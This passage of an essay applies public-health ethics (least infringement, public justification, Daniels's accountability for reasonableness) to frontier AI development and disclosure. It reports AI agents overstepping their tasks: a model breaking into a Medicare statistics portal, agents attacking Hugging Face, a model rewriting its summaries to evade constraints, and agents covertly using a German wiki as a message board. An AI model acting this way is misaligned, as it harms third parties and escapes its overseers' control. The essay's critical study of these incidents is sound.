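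Amodei also argues that a company at the frontier can make its rivals safer. When recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, Anthropic asks them to tell those companies which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says the companies then become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

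Competition matters to the least infringement condition. A developer could reasonably reject a longer wait if it simply let a careless rival launch first, because that would protect people less well. But this excuses a developer only from delays longer than its lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. A company that could wait four months then should explain why it can wait only 14 days now. It may have a good reason, such as having lost its lead, but it would have to give evidence.

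Competition does not excuse every kind of carelessness either. Better containment of tests requires money and some time, but far less time than a year's delay. Stronger security even helps a company compete, because the company's models become harder to steal.

Rules that applied to every company would remove much of the excuse. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman agreeing with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", but they differ over how to do it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's November proposal relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block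 a model's training or release.

Governments may not cooperate with a pause. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's government was also hostile to it. Bostrom lists ways a pause could do harm. It could come too early and make people less willing to pause later, or drive the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, with limits on hardware and a clear test for ending it, but they don't show that the current pace is the safest one available.

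### Measuring what a delay buys

The most important unknown is still how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan notes that regulators can't get a reliable number from Amodei's optimism about studying current models.

Anthropic could use its delay to start measuring whether extra time improves containment. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that figure doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain. Before training begins in January, it could repeat a fixed set of containment tests, chosen by outsiders, and publish how often its agents went beyond their assigned tasks before and after the delay. If six weeks of work halved that rate, Anthropic would struggle to justify refusing another six weeks, but if the rate barely changed, more time alone would probably not make the next model safe to train.

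Developers could also state in advance which test results would make them stop, what they would have to fix before resuming, and how long their lead would allow them to wait. A developer would meet the least infringement condition if it had taken every precaution that didn't greatly reduce general AI's protection against other existential risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each taken some of these precautions, but neither has shown that it couldn't safely wait longer.

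## Public justification to the people put at risk

The fifth condition requires a developer to tell the people it puts at risk what it is infringing and why, even if it has taken every reasonable precaution. Its reasons must be ones they could in principle accept.

### Reasons that other people could accept

An AI developer can't justify a risk of death to a nurse in Lagos by saying that its investors expect it, because she has no share in the profits. Protection from pandemics and nuclear war is a better kind of reason, since those dangers threaten her too.

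Whether she would gain that protection depends on the figures. In the earlier example, launching general AI raised the average person's risk over the next 40 years from about 4% to 10%, and improved humanity's chances only in the longer run. An honest developer would have to tell her that it wanted her to bear more danger for the sake of people who live later. She might accept that, since people make sacrifices for their grandchildren. But the developer could truthfully say it was protecting *her* only if it first got the transition risk below about 4%. Without the numbers, she can't tell which explanation is true.

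Childress and colleagues accept that individual interests must sometimes yield to collective needs, but they want agencies to make such trade-offs openly and to acknowledge that people's fundamental well-being is at stake. An AI developer that talks only about cures does not acknowledge this.

### Asking people before the decision

An agency can justify a policy after it has chosen it. Public accountability, the broader idea in the 2002 paper, also requires the agency to seek people's views while it is deciding, and even while it is assessing the risks.

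Childress and colleagues illustrate this with dioxin, a toxic chemical that concerns people living near waste incinerators. Scientists can measure how the dose affects health. But when a community argues about where to put an incinerator, dioxin is only one of many hazardous chemicals involved, and people worry about other outcomes besides cancer. An agency that studied only dioxin and cancer could do excellent science and still fail to address the community's other concerns.

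An AI developer could make the same mistake by carefully measuring whether its model helps a novice build a virus. People outside the company might care more about who would control a general AI, or why the project can't wait ten years. If the developer consults them only after choosing its tests, it may never study those questions.

The 2002 paper takes its account of a fair process from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, discusses how health systems decide which new drugs and procedures to pay for. People reasonably disagree about the principles, such as how much priority to give the worst off, so he looks for a process that they can all regard as fair. His article sets out publicity, relevance and appeals, and the full framework, as *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes it, also includes enforcement:

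- **Publicity:** decision-makers make their reasons public.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people would agree that the reasons bear on the shared goal.
- **Appeals:** people can challenge a decision and get it revised.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the rest happens.

*What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* interprets publicity as a duty on leaders to "push" the message out to every part of the public. By that standard, posting a long technical report online that only specialists read would not be enough.

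Daniels meant the process for private insurers as well as public agencies, so a developer can't easily object that it suits only governments. He also cites a study of committees on new medical technologies, in which the cardiac committee's single lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three. A company that put one member of the public on its safety board might learn little from that person.

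### What a developer may keep secret

Daniels says there must be "no secrets where justice is involved". The 2002 paper is a little more lenient, with a footnote that allows an agency, in rare cases, to temporarily limit the disclosure of some information for reasons such as national security, unreliable data or harmful publicity.

Trade secrecy fits this exception badly. The footnote's examples concern harming or misleading the public, whereas a leaked training method would mainly cost the company money. The company would also want to keep the method secret for as long as it was valuable, possibly for years. But people don't need to know the method. A drug company can publish a medicine's side effects without publishing its manufacturing process, and a developer can likewise publish its estimate of the transition risk without explaining how it trains its models.

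The risk of misuse is a better reason for secrecy. If a developer discovered a prompt that made its model design a dangerous pathogen, publishing the prompt would help attackers, so the developer could withhold it until it had fixed the weakness. The same reason wouldn't justify hiding the overall risk. Amodei publicly put that risk at 10 to 25% in 2023, and such a figure probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

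A developer with a very uncertain estimate could still publish a range, such as 2% to 20%, and explain why it is so wide. The developer might cite the footnote's mention of unreliable data as a reason not to publish, but people would want to know before a project goes ahead that its developer is unsure whether it will kill everyone.

### What developers publish about risk

Developers already publish a good deal about the safety of individual models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes evaluations that often start from a threat model, an account of how harm might occur, and focus on capabilities that could lead to harmful behaviour. OpenAI uses the results in planning training, launch and mitigation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI publishes the results of its mitigations in a report on each model and,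 under EU rules, considers at least every six months whether to update it.

Such evaluations help people judge whether a model is safe enough to train further or release, but they help much less in judging the risk-reduction claim. A low score on a test of virus-building knowledge doesn't show how likely the developer's whole programme is to end in catastrophe, because that also depends on models the developer hasn't built yet. Even perfect safety results would not be a reason to build general AI.

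To justify the programme, a developer would have to state the total risk it is imposing, the benefit that makes the risk worthwhile and the alternatives it has rejected. The statement could be quite short. A developer might write that it estimates the transition risk at 5% and the background risk at 0.07% a year, that it expects general AI to remove most of the background risk, and that it has rejected a ten-year delay because safety research has stalled. Outsiders could then check each part, work out that a 5% risk to eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and ask for evidence that the research has stalled.

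In October, Altman at least gave the public a reason to accept some bad things, but that reason doesn't justify accepting a risk of extinction.

Publishing a safety policy doesn't help much if people can't agree on what it requires. Fortune (2026) reports that in February, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The agents reportedly operated by themselves for days, so the safeguards would seem to apply even on OpenAI's interpretation. An independent body with the power to interpret such policies could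 settle these disputes.

### The Medicare breach

How a company reports its own accidents is some guide to how openly it would explain a larger risk. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was asked to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme.

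OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November to reconstruct most of what followed. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) gives the last two dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
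|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
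| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The footnote's exception for unreliable data hardly covers this delay, although it resembles OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI could have told the agency in August that it had found a likely break-in and was still checking the details. Because it didn't, the portal stayed online for another month with a weakness that somebody else might have found.

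The email was also inaccurate, despite the wait. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its statement at the end of September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Between the email and that statement, officials had repeated the reassurance in a briefing for their minister.

The Australian government was slow too. Its staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without "mutual agreement". Before the portal went offline, there was a good reason to keep quiet, because publicity might have led attackers to the weakness. That reason was much weaker afterwards, although staff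 were still checking what the model had done. The public waited another nine days to be told.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* provides some evidence that it has, reporting that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

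OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that it might otherwise have gone undiscovered. But people can't demand an explanation for a breach they have never heard of, which is the weakness of relying on voluntary disclosure.

### Deadlines that a company sets for itself

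On 16 September, while the Australian public still knew nothing about the breach, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out new rules for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no deadline for complex ones.

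The complex cases include many of those that matter most to outsiders. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the category is meant particularly for incidents involving third parties and would have included the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably have included the Medicare breach too, so the new deadlines would not have helped. A better rule would give OpenAI as long as it needed to investigate but only a day or two to warn the people affected.

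OpenAI published six reports with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which a model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such edits. It warned readers not to treat the reports as a guide to how often misalignment occurs. The warning is sensible, because 27 edits in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than 27 in a billion. But people deciding whether to accept a risk need to know how often things go wrong, so the reports should also include the number of runs.

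OpenAI had not disclosed another incident, in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki starting in mid-May, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

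OpenAI explained that the incident resembled others it had already shared and that it didn't count as a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Neither explanation is close to the footnote's exceptions. The resemblance was a reason to disclose the incident, because it suggested that the problem was recurring.

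Existing rules may miss such cases. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. Early warnings often fall outside such categories because they may do little damage themselves, even though they matter for what they suggest about more capable systems.

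The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, have revealed similar incidents months after they happened.

### Outside evaluators and disclosure laws

If someone independent can check what a developer says, people don't have to rely only on what the developer chooses to tell them. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* reports that Altman has also called independent auditors a good idea and said that companies needn't wait for legislation to start providing more assurance.

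An evaluator with access to internal records could have known about the Medicare breach in August and asked why Services Australia didn't know. Outsiders have been useful even without such access. A group of researchers documented the wiki edits, and The Business Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties made it public.

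Evaluators would be less useful if the company could choose them, restrict what they saw or stop them from publishing. Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, ran exercises meant to be isolated from the internet, but a set-up mistake let the models connect to it. And an evaluator whose job is to check safeguards may never consider whether building general AI is justified.

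Laws could provide the enforcement that Daniels's framework requires. OpenAI already has duties under EU rules and a California law, and according to Blockport it has made a different subsidiary responsible for each. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. Such a duty would have shortened the wait over Medicare. A law would help with the risk-reduction claim only if it also made developers publish their estimate of the total risk and their case for imposing it.

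### People who have no vote

Australians don't elect OpenAI's board or California's legislators. After the breach, they still got an apology, a promise of a local task force with independent experts, and a senior executive to question, though Altman himself declined to appear. They got these mainly because their government could embarrass the company, investigate whether it had broken the law and threaten new regulation.

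People in other countries may have less influence than Australians. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents with its agents, but a small, poor country would find it harder than Australia to get an executive to fly in and answer questions. Yet its people would lose as much as Australians if general AI caused human extinction.

A company can therefore give reasons to people who have no vote over it, and answer their objections, if it is willing. It is much harder to give them the right of appeal that Daniels describes, because an appeal requires somebody with the power to change the decision. Australia's inquiry could ask Kwon any question, but it couldn't stop a training run in California. A developer could partly fill this gap by agreeing in advance to follow the rulings of an international panel. A treaty would be more reliable, since a company can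 withdraw its own promise.

Some critics want to take the decision away from companies. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who thinks society should "deliberate broadly about how to proceed" and democratic government should set the agenda. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations are in place. The bill would give Americans a say through Congress, but people in other countries would still depend on Congress to consider them.

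### Does justification require consent?

The 2002 wording doesn't require the public's consent, but other people ask for more. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

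There are reasons not to go this far. People may oppose or support a project because they have been misled about it, and a majority can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

But the test of "reasons they could accept" is dangerously easy to pass if the developer judges its own reasons. A landlord who wants to enter a tenant's flat can always think of a reason the tenant *could* accept, and the obvious way to check is to ask the tenant. Similarly, a developer that has never asked the people it endangers is guessing at what they would accept, and it has a financial interest in guessing that they would accept its reasons.

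The available polling gives some reason to doubt that the public would accept the risk-reduction claim. In an August 2026 survey of Australians by JWS Research, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% were unsure, The Straits Times reports. The survey was taken before the public heard about the Medicare breach. But it was about AI in general. Someone who worries about scams or unemployment might still accept general AI as protection against pandemics, and someone who likes chatbots might be horrified by a 5% risk of extinction. The figures show that many Australians are wary of AI, but not whether they would reject the risk-reduction claim.

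The most defensible position is that public justification requires good reasons, and that people's actual responses are the best evidence of whether the reasons are good. A developer could go ahead despite some opposition and still meet the fifth condition. But if most well-informed people in many countries rejected its reasons, it would have to show what they had got wrong. Even if everyone found its reasons acceptable, the developer, as a private company, would still lack a mandate.

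### Putting the reasons to the test

A developer could start by publishing its case for training its next frontier model before training begins. The case would include its estimates of the risk and the benefit, the alternatives it has considered and the evidence that would change its mind.

The developer could then pay an independent body to present this case to randomly chosen panels of citizens in perhaps ten countries, most of them without a leading AI company. Critics and supporters would each choose some of the expert advisers. The panels would say whether they thought the reasons were relevant and honest, and whether they accepted the risk. The developer would have to answer their objections in writing and list the changes it had made in response. If most panels found the reasons acceptable and some of their objections had altered the plan, the developer would have a strong claim to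 have met the condition. If the objections never led to any changes, the exercise would have served mainly as publicity for the developer.

Pollsters could also ask about the real choice. They might describe a system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone but would end a yearly risk of 0.07% from other causes, and ask whether a company should build it now, wait until that 5% chance has fallen to 1%, or never build it. Asking the same people again after they had heard both sides would show how much their answers depended on misunderstandings.

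After an incident, outside evaluators could publish how long each company took to tell the people affected and how long the public took to find out. In the Medicare case, those delays were at least 29 and 43 days, counting from 12 August. OpenAI's 48-hour warning to New South Wales shows it can do much better, and evaluators could check whether it does so every time.
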